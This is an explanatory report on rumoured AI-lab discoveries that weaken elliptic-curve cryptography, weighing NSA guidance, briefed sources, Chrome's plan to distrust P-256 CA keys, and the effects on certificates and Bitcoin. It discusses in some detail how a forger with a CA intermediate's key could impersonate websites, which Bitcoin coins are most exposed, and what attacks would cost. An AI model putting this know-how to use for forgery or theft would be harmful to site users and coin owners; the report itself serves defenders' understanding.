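The tone of the guidance is also new, and a list from 2015 doesn't explain it. But Hurst describes two other reasons the NSA had to hurry in December 2026: AI is getting better at mathematics, so more surprises are likely, and federal agencies are very slow to change their systems. His example is DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the internet's address book so that nobody can redirect visitors to a false site. OMB gave agencies until December 2009 to adopt it, and nearly seventeen years later NIST can still find federal addresses without signatures.

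An official notice also helps buyers. Hurst imagines a buyer writing a hardware contract who asks how the vendor would change the algorithm that checks the device's software. If the vendor would have to replace the whole circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product and give the procurement office the NSA's advice as the reason.

These are good reasons for a warning, but they don't explain why the NSA mentioned discoveries by AI companies when it could have cited only the January deadline. The urgency therefore does suggest that the findings were serious, but Valsorda didn't need a list of algorithms to see that, because the NSA had said so directly. The urgency doesn't indicate whether the findings affect RSA or elliptic curves, since a weakness in either would be a reason to hurry.

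### What the labs' statement added

When Kobeissi and Hurst wrote, one could still doubt that any new attack on the cryptography in use existed. Anthropic and OpenAI removed that doubt on December 5. Their statement neither confirmed nor contradicted Valsorda, because it did not rule out RSA, elliptic curves or the original form of Diffie–Hellman as targets.

They did make his conclusion easier to defend, because the list now has to settle only a narrower question. By linking to the NSA notice, the labs confirmed that the agency knew about their findings when it told operators what to use as a stopgap. The NSA had little to lose by leaving a sound algorithm off its list, but recommending one it knew was badly weakened would have endangered its own classified networks. The NSA's permission to use an algorithm is therefore better evidence about its security than a flag against it.

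The argument then works by elimination. The NSA permits RSA-3072 and tolerates RSA-2048, so it probably knows of no serious attack on RSA. It also permits 3,072-bit Diffie–Hellman, through CNSA 1.0, and P-384. That leaves the smaller curves, which is Valsorda's answer. The argument doesn't rely on P-256 being missing from the list.

This inference from the list could still be wrong for several reasons. The people who wrote the guidance may not have been among the few who knew the details of the findings. The NSA may have left CNSA 1.0 alone because foreign codebreakers would have learned from any change where to look. Both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography might be affected, by an attack that requires too many resources to matter during a short transition. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, whose company had received a briefing, told engineers to assume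 that RSA was affected as well.

If the elimination is right, it also gives a rough idea of how bad the damage could be. Suppose the attack removes the same fraction of bits from every curve, and the NSA would not accept P-384 if it were weaker than RSA-2048. P-384 must then have at least 112 of its 192 bits left, and P-256 at least about 75 of its 128. If the number of bits left grew only with the square root of the curve's size, as it might with a cleverer attack, the minimum for P-256 would be about 91. An attack of 2^75 steps would be within reach of a rich government, while one of 2^91 would be very hard for anyone. Both figures depend on assumptions that only someone who has read the findings can check.

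The list is least useful for judging how the damage differs between curves of the same size. Garrett reasons that if P-256 is weak, the NSA's other examples are mostly weak too, so it is sensible to suspect Ed25519 and secp256k1 (Bitcoin's curve). But the list also includes Ed448 and the larger Brainpool curves, so being on it is not much of a reason for suspicion. The better reason is that a method that worked on elliptic curves in general would affect all three 256-bit curves about equally, though one that exploited P-256's particular prime or equation might leave Curve25519 and secp256k1 untouched. None of the three is on CNSA 1.0 or CNSA 2.0, so the NSA would have told operators to look for them either way.

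## What briefed people and unnamed sources have said

The NSA's choice of stopgaps points to the smaller elliptic curves, but only by elimination. In the same week, a few people made more direct claims after being briefed or hearing from someone who seemed to know. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and would risk losing access to more information if they talked. They therefore have a strong reason not to correct an account that is wrong.

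### Matthew Prince and Schneier's source

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, probably has the best access of the people who have publicly said which algorithms to worry about. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote on X on December 2, in a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Prince did not say in the quoted passages who gave the briefing. He suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards than "post-quantum", which hints at a classical attack but is weak evidence of one. His guidance on which algorithms to worry about was "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography."

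That advice covers nearly all the public-key cryptography that the new standards replace, and it doesn't describe the findings. Someone who had heard only about a weakness in P-256 could have given the same advice, because a quantum computer would break RSA too and because naming only elliptic curves would have given away the secret.

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, had less access and made a narrower claim. In Schneier (2026), *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a blog post of December 3, he first inferred from the NSA's list that there was a break in elliptic curves, and quoted Valsorda's argument about 256-bit curves. In the last of several updates, he wrote that he had "just heard from a reliable source that ECC P-256 was broken". He reminded readers that cryptographers have their own sense of "broken", and said he didn't know the details,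 "and they matter". He added that "other things are safe (for now)", but didn't say whether this was the source's claim or his own conclusion.

Schneier vouches for the source's reliability but does not say how the source knew. His experience gives his judgment some weight, though a reliable person can still pass on a rumour. He also thought "panicked" statements about the affair were unwarranted, and linked that word to Prince's post.

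### The conflict over RSA

Prince's advice seems to contradict a report in the Financial Times on December 3. According to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter who said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048. Wang has since cited the same article for a broader claim, that the discovery "does not affect RSA".

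The claim reasonably extends to longer keys, since a method that can't factor a 2,048-bit number will not factor a 3,072-bit one. Inferring "not affected" from "not compromised" is riskier. If a new method reduced RSA-2048 from 112 bits of security to 105, an attack would need 1/128 as much computation but would still be far from feasible. Someone who knew of the method could therefore truthfully say that RSA-2048 was not compromised.

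Constantin notes that the labs' statement of December 5 confirmed what the Financial Times had reported two days earlier, that the findings came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The newspaper's two sources were therefore right about something the companies had not yet made public. That makes them more credible than an anonymous post, but it doesn't prove they understood the mathematics.

Prince made the conflict harder to resolve. When someone on X asked whether RSA-2048 had been broken, he replied, "There are things worse than that", and then deleted the reply, bloomingbit reports. He could have meant that both RSA and something else were broken, or that RSA was fine and the real problem was worse. The second reading would fit elliptic curves, because they protect the key exchange in most web connections. He may have deleted the reply because it was ambiguous.

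Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, describes two weeks of earlier rumours, including false claims on social media that RSA had been broken. Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a "very significant" result, said that it did not concern RSA. He was probably referring to the lattice papers, so his remark is not evidence about the undisclosed findings.

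The RSA rumour also shows how one claim can come to look like several without any new evidence. Tangermann (2026) recounts in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Elon Musk said he was hearing it "from a few people". Germany's information security agency then announced that it was reviewing claims of a break in RSA-2048. Tangermann's headline presented this as a warning from the agency that RSA "may have been cracked".

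| Who spoke | Access | On elliptic curves | On RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew Prince | Received a briefing | Assume they are affected | Assume it is affected |
| Schneier's source | Not stated | P-256 is "broken" | Perhaps among the "other things" that are safe |
| Two sources of the Financial Times | "Familiar with the matter" | No claim reported | RSA-2048 is not compromised |
| Ollie Whitehouse, UK National Cyber Security Centre | Received a briefing from the NSA | Named no algorithm | Named no algorithm |
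| Rob Joyce | Formerly of the NSA | Named no algorithm | Named no algorithm |

The Financial Times report deserves more weight on RSA than Prince's advice, because it is a claim about the findings themselves. It also agrees with the NSA's willingness to tolerate RSA-2048 in older systems. The labs' own statement does not settle the question, because the labs did not say how many math problems were involved. The Associated Press report carried as ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) says the models found weaknesses in "some of the complex math problems" behind encryption. That wording is the reporter's paraphrase, so the plural is only weak evidence that both factoring and discrete logarithms were involved.

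Whitehouse told the Financial Times that the discovery concerned "other" algorithms in use, meaning ones outside Anthropic's lattice work. He spoke of "a discovery", while the US agencies had written "discoveries". The two labs may have found the same thing, or the NSA may have briefed its British counterpart on only one finding.

Joyce, who led the NSA's cybersecurity work until 2024, is the least alarmed of the five. In a LinkedIn post that Soghoian summarises, he wrote that people were reading too much into the advisories, and that the migration was a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. Soghoian does not say whether Joyce had received a briefing. Joyce's judgment is useful mainly because he knows how the agency writes such documents. It doesn't conflict with the account from Schneier's source, because a weakness in P-256 that is very expensive to exploit would also be a strategic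 problem.

### The N/3 rumour

By December 5 the mathematical consultant John D. Cook had heard more specific speculation that a new algorithm reduces the security of an N-bit elliptic curve from N/2 bits to N/3, and that nothing has changed for RSA. Cook found this more believable than the earlier rumours, which had gone from "encryption is broken" to "RSA and ECC are broken". He named no source.

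Others give the rumoured figure as n^(1/3), where n is the number of points on the curve. This is equivalent to 2^(N/3), because n is about 2^N, where N is the number of bits. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, used the n^(1/3) form in a December 7 post titled *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026). He called the attack "rumored" and said it would make some deployed systems attackable in practice, though at very great expense.

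On the same day, Eli Ben-Sasson, chief executive of the blockchain company StarkWare, publicly gave a similar figure. According to EconoTimes' *StarkWare CEO Warns Potential Algorithm Could Threaten 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Systems* (2026), he said that an AI research group may have found such a method, estimated its complexity at roughly n^(1/3), and said the work might become public within a month. A named source has more to lose from being wrong, but the article does not give the basis for his estimate, so the claim remains a rumour.

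For a 256-bit curve, the rumoured attack would take 2^(256/3) steps, or about 2^85.3. The square-root attack takes 2^128 steps, about 7 trillion (2^42.7) times as many. The table applies the same rule to other curves. Its step counts for the published attacks come from cryptography.consulting's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?*, except the one for Ed448. The last column assumes the imaginary machine from the first section, which performs a billion billion steps every second.

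| Curve | Best published attack | Rumoured attack | Machine time for the rumoured attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-192 | 2^96 | 2^64 | 18 seconds |
| Curve25519 | 2^126 | 2^84 | 7 months |
| P-256 and secp256k1 | 2^128 | 2^85 | 18 months |
| P-384 | 2^192 | 2^128 | 11 trillion years |
| Ed448 | About 2^224 | 2^149 | Far longer |

If the rumour is true, P-384 would have 128 bits of security, the level engineers thought P-256 had. In *Goldilocks and Elliptic Curve Cryptography*, Cook (2026) argues that anyone leaving 256-bit curves has good reasons to choose Ed448 instead.

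These numbers fit the NSA guidance well. P-256 would have 85 bits of security, less than RSA-2048's 112, while P-384 would still have more. That would explain why the NSA tolerates short RSA keys but tells operators to look for P-256. But the guidance appeared before the rumour, which may have been shaped to fit it. Someone looking for a simple formula that makes P-256 too weak but leaves P-384 acceptable would soon arrive at N/3.

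Mathematically, the rumour is surprising but not absurd, since some families of curves already have shortcuts that beat the square-root attack.

The rumoured attack also differs from the subexponential ones that kjfriedo and 菅野 describe. The subexponential attacks would beat any n^(1/3) method on large enough curves, while the rumoured attack would already matter at 256 bits. The claim that "AI has broken elliptic curves" could refer to either kind.

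Whoever has such an algorithm could prove it without revealing how it works. If outsiders chose a random public key on P-192 and the lab returned the private key, that would convince most cryptographers, because the best published attack takes 2^96 steps and the rumoured one would take only 2^64.

### What the rumoured attack would cost

Cook estimates that an attack with 2^85 steps would use enough energy to bring a lake to the boil and cost around $100 million. He made the rough calculation in several ways and got costs between $10 million and $1 billion, because the energy used per step depends on how specialised the hardware is. He assumes that each step takes as much work as testing one AES key.

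Bitcoin mining provides a rough check on Cook's range. In late 2025 the world's miners were computing about 10^21 hashes per second, and at that rate 2^85.3 hashes take between 13 and 14 hours. Miners receive about 450 new coins a day. At $51,000 per coin, roughly the low that bloomingbit reports for December 3, the coins they receive in those 13 to 14 hours are worth about $13 million, close to the bottom of Cook's range. The true cost of an attack is likely to be higher, because one step of an attack on an elliptic curve would probably need more circuitry than a hash, and an attacker would first have to design and manufacture the chips.

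The biggest uncertainty is in the rumour itself, because a formula such as n^(1/3) leaves out constant factors. If each step took a thousand times as much work as Cook assumes, the cost would rise from $100 million to $100 billion.

Cook found some support in a post by Justin Drake, a cryptocurrency researcher, who told people with less than $10 million in assets that they did not need to do anything yet. Cook suggests Drake may have reached a similar estimate of the cost. That is plausible, but Drake could have started from the same rumour, in which case the two estimates would not be independent.

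### The unknown conditions of the attack

Nobody has said publicly what an attacker needs besides the public key. int08h lists some possibilities that would lead to very different outcomes.

The attack might need many signatures from one device. Every ECDSA signature uses a new secret random number, and published attacks can already recover a private key from many signatures if those numbers are slightly biased. Such an attack would endanger a busy web server that signs thousands of connections a minute much more than a certificate authority's top-level key, which signs very little. It wouldn't affect key exchange, because key shares aren't used to sign anything, so recorded traffic would stay secret. The labs described a weakness in the underlying mathematics, which fits a problem with the curves themselves better but doesn't rule out an attack that needs many signatures.

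The attack might instead need a huge table, computed once for each curve. All P-256 keys use the same curve, so one table would work against all of them. Cryptographers have known for more than a decade that such a table can reduce the work of breaking each key to about n^(1/3) steps, the rumoured figure. But computing the table takes about n^(2/3) steps, or 2^171 for a 256-bit curve. That is far more than attacking one key directly, so the method is useless in practice. The rumour could be a garbled version of this old result, or the labs could have found a much faster way to build the table.

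The difference matters for Drake's advice. A thief has no reason to spend $10 million on the key to a wallet containing $50,000, but if the $10 million is spent on the table and each key after that costs $100, small wallets are not safe.

Memory could matter as much as the number of steps. The square-root attack can run with modest storage. If the rumoured attack had to store a 32-byte entry for each of its 2^85 steps, it would need more than 10^27 bytes. That is far more than all the digital storage in the world, so nobody could run it.

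It is also unclear which curves the attack works on. P-256 is the only one sources have named consistently, according to int08h, though one anonymous source also named Curve25519. The worst case int08h lists is an attack that needs only the public key and also works on Curve25519 and pairings.

### When several reports share one source

Prince, Schneier's source, the Financial Times and the N/3 rumour are all consistent with someone having weakened 256-bit curves. Their agreement is stronger evidence if the reports have independent origins. Suppose each report is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, and a reader starts at even odds. One report raises the probability to 75 per cent, and three independent reports raise it to 96 per cent. If the second and third only repeat the first, the probability stays at 75 per cent.

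There is good reason to suspect that some of these people were repeating what others had said. Valsorda published his inference on the evening of December 2, European time, and it spread quickly among cryptographers. Schneier's source spoke to him less than a day later. Schneier was reassured that the tip matched "the collective hunches of the cryptographers", but the tip could have come from those hunches. Cook and Buterin were repeating a rumour, and Ben-Sasson may have been too.

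A shared source is less of a problem if that source knows the answer. Anyone who really knows must have learned it from the two labs, directly or through the government. Two people who attended the same briefing can confirm that it took place and what the speaker said, but they can't catch the speaker's mistakes or omissions.

Claims also tend to lose their qualifications as they spread. Two days after Valsorda published his hedged inference, Wang stated as fact that the NSA's announcement concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, citing Valsorda. Wang's statement is therefore not independent evidence for the claim.

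Reports published after December 5 add little on this point. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a December 6 Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA they were making much faster progress on breaking encryption than expected. If so, Google may be a third lab with its own evidence that AI can weaken existing cryptography. But Mowshowitz does not say whether Google worked on elliptic curves, so this account can't count as a separate report that P-256 is broken.

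## How browsers, certificate authorities and markets reacted

If a company has been briefed, its changes may be better evidence about the undisclosed findings than its statements, because replacing the keys behind a quarter of the web's certificates takes far more work than repeating a rumour. Cloudflare's chief executive says his company was briefed. Google announced the largest change of the week but did not mention a briefing.

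### Chrome's deadline for P-256

On December 3, Chrome's security team wrote in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027, Chrome "intends to stop trusting" certificate authority (CA) keys that use P-256. Anyone who visits a site whose certificate depends on such a key will see a full-page warning. Hurst explains in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026) that the rule covers all publicly trusted CAs, whatever the date of the certificate, but not private CAs that an organisation has added to Chrome.

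Google asks the owners of affected sites to get a new certificate from a CA that doesn't use a P-256 key, ideally one that meets CNSA 1.0. It also urges all site owners to move their own keys off P-256 and to turn on X25519MLKEM768, the common hybrid key exchange. CircleID's *Chrome Plans to End Trust in P-256 CA Keys in March 2027* explains that neither request is part of the March deadline. Hurst says most owners won't need to do anything because their CA or hosting company will switch them at a routine renewal.

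Google did not explain why it had picked P-256, and wrote only of "increased urgency" and "emerging attacks". Martin (2026), in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate*, attributes the first phrase to the NSA, while the German blog post *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) points out that Google never mentions the agency. But Google linked the words "CNSA 1.0 compliant" to the NSA guidance of December 2, so the Chrome team knew the document and may have taken the idea from it.

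### Root, intermediate and site

In the simple picture, a CA signs a website's certificate directly. In practice there is usually another certificate in between. Cyber Security News Report's *Chrome will distrust P-256 CA keys on March 15, 2027* (2026) gives the chain for signal.org, the website of the messaging app Signal, as it stood on December 4:

1. The root certificate comes with the browser. It belongs to Google Trust Services, Google's own CA, whose elliptic-curve roots have P-384 keys.
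2. The root key signs the certificate of an intermediate called WE1, which does the daily work of issuing certificates. WE1 has a P-256 key.
3. WE1's key signs the certificate for signal.org, which contains the site's own public key.

Chrome's rule applies to the keys in the first two certificates, so this chain fails because of WE1. Chrome will keep accepting the chain for the technology forum news.ycombinator.com, which has the reverse arrangement. The site's own key is on P-256, but the Let's Encrypt keys above it are on P-384.

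Changing signal.org's own key to RSA would not protect the site from an attacker who had worked out WE1's private key. The attacker could generate a new key pair, write a certificate that ties signal.org to the new public key, and sign it as WE1. The browser would find a valid signature and connect to the attacker. Moving to another CA would not help Signal either, because a browser that still trusts WE1 will accept WE1's signature for any website. Only the browser makers can prevent the attack, by making their browsers reject WE1's key.

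Chrome also requires evidence that public logs have recorded each certificate, a system called Certificate Transparency. If the forger submits her forged certificate to the logs, Signal can see it there. To hide it, she has to forge the logs' signatures too, although many logs also sign with P-256.

Industry rules limit new website certificates to 200 days, and to 100 days from March 15, 2027, according to Encryption Consulting. A certificate authority (CA) key usually stays in use for years. Cook estimated that the rumoured attack would cost $100 million per key. Almost no single website would be worth that much to an attacker, but a CA key such as WE1's might be.

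### The work for certificate authorities

Hurst, who founded Google Trust Services, downloaded the certificates of every CA that Chrome trusts and found 340 with P-256 keys. They belong to eight of the 43 organisations in Chrome's program. By his count, about 23 per cent of the web's unexpired certificates depend on one of these keys, and he gives Chrome's figure as about 25 per cent.

| Owner | Share of all unexpired certificates that depend on its P-256 keys | P-256 intermediates | Intermediates on larger curves |
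|---|---|---|---|
| Google Trust Services | 15.2% | 9 | 0 |
| Sectigo | 5.8% | 248 | 30 |
| SSL.com | 2.0% | 4 | 48 |
| Five others together | Under 0.1% | 76 | 90 |

Google's browser team has given most of the work to Google's own certificate authority, during weeks when many companies forbid changes to their systems. SSL.com can issue from intermediate certificates it already has. Google Trust Services had no intermediates on a larger curve, so it is suspending issuance of elliptic-curve certificates while it sets some up, CircleID reports, and has made RSA its default.

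This reverses a recent policy. According to Google Trust Services' *August 2025* (2025), a notice to customers, a number of Google services would move from RSA to elliptic-curve certificates in the second quarter of 2026, because the latter are smaller and need less computing power. The December decision to leave elliptic curves for RSA was therefore not a long-standing plan.

Let's Encrypt, the largest CA, has less to change because its elliptic-curve roots and intermediates already use P-384. Its *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026), also from December 3, recommends that programs that request certificates use P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA for the sites' own keys. One such program is Certbot, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation maintains and which serves nearly 50 million domains, according to *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren,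 2026). Faisal (2026), in *Certbot Is Dropping P-256 for P-384 Across Nearly 50 Million Domains*, reports that Certbot's default will change from P-256 to P-384 and that the foundation calls this its "most urgent priority". Most of those sites will switch without their owners doing anything.

### Possible reasons for singling out P-256

Google presents moving CAs to P-384 or RSA as part of its transition to post-quantum cryptography, but the threat from quantum computers can't explain the change, because P-384 is hardly safer from them than P-256. Hurst recalls that Google Trust Services chose P-256 for this reason, and because its signatures are smaller and faster to check. The change is worth the trouble only if Google fears a classical attack.

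Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says it has no inside knowledge, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026), a Reuters report. Its cryptographers Dennis Jackson and John Schanck nevertheless assume "a substantial advance in classical cryptanalysis" of at least one widely used system, in a passage that *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* quotes. They think this could be an "immediate but narrow threat", in which well-equipped states attack a few valuable targets. Mozilla is replacing parts of Firefox that use P-256 and talking to certificate authorities about alternatives, but it has set no date.

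A company with only public information reached the same conclusion about P-256 as Google. They differed on the deadline, which may mean that Google knows more, or only that Google is freer to set one because it owns both the most popular browser and the CA with the most to replace.

Google's treatment of RSA is harder to explain as general caution. Let's Encrypt signs its RSA certificates with 2,048-bit intermediate keys. These don't meet CNSA 1.0 and are weaker than P-256 against published attacks, yet Chrome will keep trusting them. If Google had just wanted every CA to meet the NSA's list, it would have rejected them too. The NSA guidance contains a similar exception, and the Financial Times's sources said the findings did not compromise RSA-2048. But Google could have copied the exception from the NSA, or made it because rejecting those keys would disrupt many more sites.

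Hurst had been more cautious than Valsorda about the NSA's list, but after Google's announcement he wrote that Chrome's rule supports Valsorda's reading. That seems right for P-256, but the rule isn't evidence about Curve25519 or Bitcoin's secp256k1, because public CAs for websites aren't allowed to use either.

Google gave 102 days' notice of the March 15 deadline. Many automated CAs issue certificates for 90 days, so one issued on the day of the announcement would expire on March 3. Hurst expects nearly all the affected certificates to expire before the deadline. March 15 is close to the earliest date by which routine renewals could replace most of them. The 100-day limit also begins that day, so Google may have picked the date partly for convenience.

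When browser makers learn that someone has stolen a CA's key, they usually block the key within days. If Google thought anyone could already forge WE1's signature, a wait of more than three months would be reckless. Nadim Kobeissi told Reuters that nothing in the announcements suggests the browser makers believe in "a practical break of P-256 today".

Chrome's decision to leave sites' own P-256 keys alone would make sense if the attack were very expensive for each key, as with the rumoured N/3 method, but equally if the team wanted to avoid chaos. Just over half of the certificates issued in November contained a P-256 site key, according to figures that Avesta Hojjati of the security firm Netwrix gave Reuters.

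### Merkle Tree Certificates

P-384 is only a stopgap, and signing ordinary certificates with ML-DSA, the obvious next step, would make every connection send much more data. A P-256 signature is 64 bytes, while one from the smallest version of ML-DSA is 2,420. A typical connection carries two public keys and five signatures, one each from the root, the intermediate and the server, and two from logs. Together these take up about 450 bytes with P-256 and 14,724 with ML-DSA.

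Google (2026) had announced in February that Chrome had no immediate plan to accept ordinary certificates with post-quantum signatures. It is backing a new design, Merkle Tree Certificates (MTCs), in which a CA signs a large batch of certificates at once. The method depends on a hash function H for which nobody can find two texts with the same hash. For a batch of four certificates it works like this:

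1. The CA hashes each certificate, which gives h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄.
2. It hashes them in pairs, to get h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄), and then hashes the results to get a single top value, H(h₁₂, h₃₄). It signs only this value.
3. The owner of the third certificate sends it to the browser along with h₄ and h₁₂.
4. The browser computes h₃ from the certificate, then h₃₄, then the top value, and compares the result with the one the CA signed.

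Changing one letter of the certificate would change the top value. Doubling the batch adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a million certificates needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

Most of the saving comes from sending the top values to browsers in advance, in the background. The server then sends only its own public key, its signature and the 640-byte proof, about 4,400 bytes in all, without any CA signature. A browser that hasn't yet received the latest top value needs a larger certificate that includes signatures, so servers will have to keep both kinds. Feisty Duck's *The State of Post Quantum Cryptography* expects public websites to go from one or two certificates to perhaps four or five, and says engineers will have to rebuild the software that requests them.

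The design also replaces the separate logs. Help Net Security's *Let’s Encrypt works toward post-quantum certificates at web scale* explains that an MTC exists only as an entry in the tree, so a CA can't issue one without recording it there.

MTCs were planned before December. heise online's *Post-Quantum without bloated handshakes* reported in June that Let's Encrypt would start tests at the end of 2026 and offer the certificates in 2027. Let's Encrypt now aims for early February, though it says the timing also depends on browsers and others. Google expects CAs to have MTCs available "very early next year". Cloudflare wants to be ready to issue them by the end of March, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). These dates show that the companies are in a hurry, but they are little evidence of which algorithm is weak,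 because all of the companies had already chosen this design.

### Other browsers and server software

Key exchange needed less new work because browsers already supported a post-quantum method, X25519MLKEM768. Firefox, Chrome and Edge added it in late 2024 and Safari in September 2025, according to *Is your key exchange post-quantum?* (2026), a page that tests browsers and websites. TecStudio's *Firefox acelera criptografia mais forte após alerta da NSA* (2026) reports that 52 per cent of Firefox connections already use post-quantum key exchange. Cloudflare gives a figure of 73 per cent for connections that people make to its network.

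Apple and Microsoft signed the eight-company statement, but the Reuters report names only Google and Mozilla as browser makers leaving P-256. By Hurst's count, Microsoft's CA has no P-256 keys to replace. Google says the makers of most other major browsers have announced support for MTCs.

Some small operators went further than Chrome. Triplebit, which runs privacy services, decided that 256-bit curves were unsafe and stopped relying on them, though it still allows hybrids that contain one. *Caddy* (Aragon, 2026) describes how Triplebit changed its web server, also called Caddy, to offer a hybrid of P-384 and ML-KEM-1024. Go, the programming language Caddy is written in, already supported that hybrid, but Caddy had no setting for it, so Aragon had to build a modified version.

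### Bitcoin

Bitcoin has no equivalent of a browser maker that can refuse a weak key. An owner spends coins by signing a transaction with a private key on the elliptic curve secp256k1, and the network accepts any valid signature. A thief who worked out the private key could move the coins, and no bank could reverse the transfer.

A thief would first need the public key. Many Bitcoin addresses contain only a hash of it, so the key stays hidden until the owner first spends from that address. The coins most at risk are at older addresses that display the key and at addresses the owner has already spent from. If an attack took months for each key, other coins would be fairly safe, because the thief would have to finish in the short time between the owner's transaction and its confirmation. Small holdings would not be worth the cost of an attack, as Justin Drake's advice implied.

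A lasting fix would take longer than on the web. The people who run the network would first have to agree on a post-quantum signature scheme, and then each owner would have to move their coins to a new kind of address.

Bitcoin traders reacted before details were available. The price closed near $59,600 on December 1, the day before the warning. By December 3 it had reached a two-year low, according to the headline of a report by Constantin, and bloomingbit put that day's low at roughly $51,000. On December 5 the labs' statement lifted the price from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 within three minutes, but it was back near $43,200 by mid-afternoon. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) cites Bitcoin Magazine for the December 5 figures.

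The rally had little basis because the labs had not said whether elliptic curves were affected, which bitcoin owners needed to know.

Bitcoin lost about as much in the two days after December 3 as in the two days before. In that time, Google announced its plan for P-256, and Schneier's tip and the N/3 rumour spread, but neither the government nor the labs published anything about elliptic curves.

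The 27 per cent fall in bitcoin's price can't be read as the probability that traders gave to a break. It would mean that they had gone from ruling out a break to giving it a 27 per cent chance only if a break made bitcoin worthless and nothing else affected its value. But the network might change its signatures in time, and many people sell in a panic only because they expect others to sell. A trader who had been briefed would also have sold, and nobody can tell from the price whether sellers were informed or frightened.

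## Secrecy, disclosure and whether the NSA already knew

Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government would not say in December which algorithms the findings affect or how badly, so Bitcoin owners and browser makers had to guess. The labs are also withholding their methods and the dates of their discoveries. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, but they apply better to the method than to the name of the affected system. The silence has also revived an older suspicion that the NSA found the same weakness years ago and kept it secret.

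### The case for withholding the findings

A researcher who reports an ordinary software bug usually waits about 90 days before publishing it, which is long enough for automatic updates to deliver a fix to most users. Replacing a cryptographic algorithm everywhere it is used takes years, so publishing a mathematical weakness in one after 90 days would show attackers how to exploit it while most systems were still vulnerable.

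Even the name of the affected system would help a rival. A lab looking for weaknesses has to divide its effort among factoring, discrete logarithms, lattices and many other problems, most of which may have no flaw to find. If it knew that an AI model had already found a flaw in one of them, it could focus all its effort there and keep going after the first attempts failed. Such a hint is more useful now than when humans did all the searching, because a company can move a thousand AI agents to a new problem in an afternoon.

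According to VandeHei, the labs have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, and some intelligence officials fear that China could steal the work and build on it. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote on December 5 that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

By that date, however, the algorithm's name was only partly secret, because any competent foreign agency could infer from the NSA's list and Chrome's deadline that P-256 deserved a close look. The labs' decision not to name it kept little from codebreakers who read Google's security blog, but a good deal more from hospital IT departments, which don't follow cryptographers' blogs.

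### The case against

Soghoian objects that silence makes people panic, and that upgrading computers in a panic is expensive. He compares the coming rush to the repairs before the year 2000, when companies fixed software that stored years as two digits, but those companies had years to plan and test. A team that changes its cryptography in a hurry can take down the system it is trying to protect. Soghoian cites a recent outage at the Federal Aviation Administration as a warning that network changes can cause outages.

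Secrecy also lets rumours spread. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks that much of the early alarm came from readers who mistook a forecast by Scott Aaronson for news. Aaronson had predicted that the labs were "sitting on one or more bombshells" and that some of the new algorithms would break systems in use. The people who knew the facts were not free to correct the misreading.

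Outsiders can't check the official reassurance either, and they can't decide what to replace first.

The last objection is that the findings may not stay secret. Geo News cites estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. The investor Nic Carter, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, to make the same discoveries six to nine months later. Mowshowitz guesses about twelve months. These are estimates of general ability, and a rival would still have to search in the right area. But if the 90-day estimate is right, somebody could repeat the work before Chrome's deadline in March.

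The two sides are closer than they sound, because the labs could publish some facts and withhold others. They could say that engineers should treat P-256 as having 85 bits of security, the rumoured figure, without explaining how the attack works. That would tell a bank nearly everything it needs, but it would also give rivals a little more than they have now, since the figure is a clue to the type of algorithm. The labs could back the figure with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing why. Shafi Goldwasser, the cryptographer whom the labs quoted in their statement, co-invented that technique.

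The public seems to gain little from keeping both the name and the strength secret after the first week of December. But publishing the method would help very few defenders, because almost none of them need to understand an attack to install ML-KEM.

### OpenAI's instruction to its researchers

On November 30, two days before the government's warning, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. In a longer excerpt quoted by int08h, Chen told staff to "tread carefully" because a breakthrough could "melt the internet", and he named four fields: integer factorisation, discrete logarithms, lattice problems and Boolean satisfiability.

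The list is too broad to show which item had worried him. It covers RSA, elliptic curves, the post-quantum standards and 3-SAT, on which OpenAI had published its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis a month earlier. Faisal (2026) adds in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'* that Chen wanted any such work kept "need-to-know", which suggests that some of it would continue. OpenAI declined to comment.

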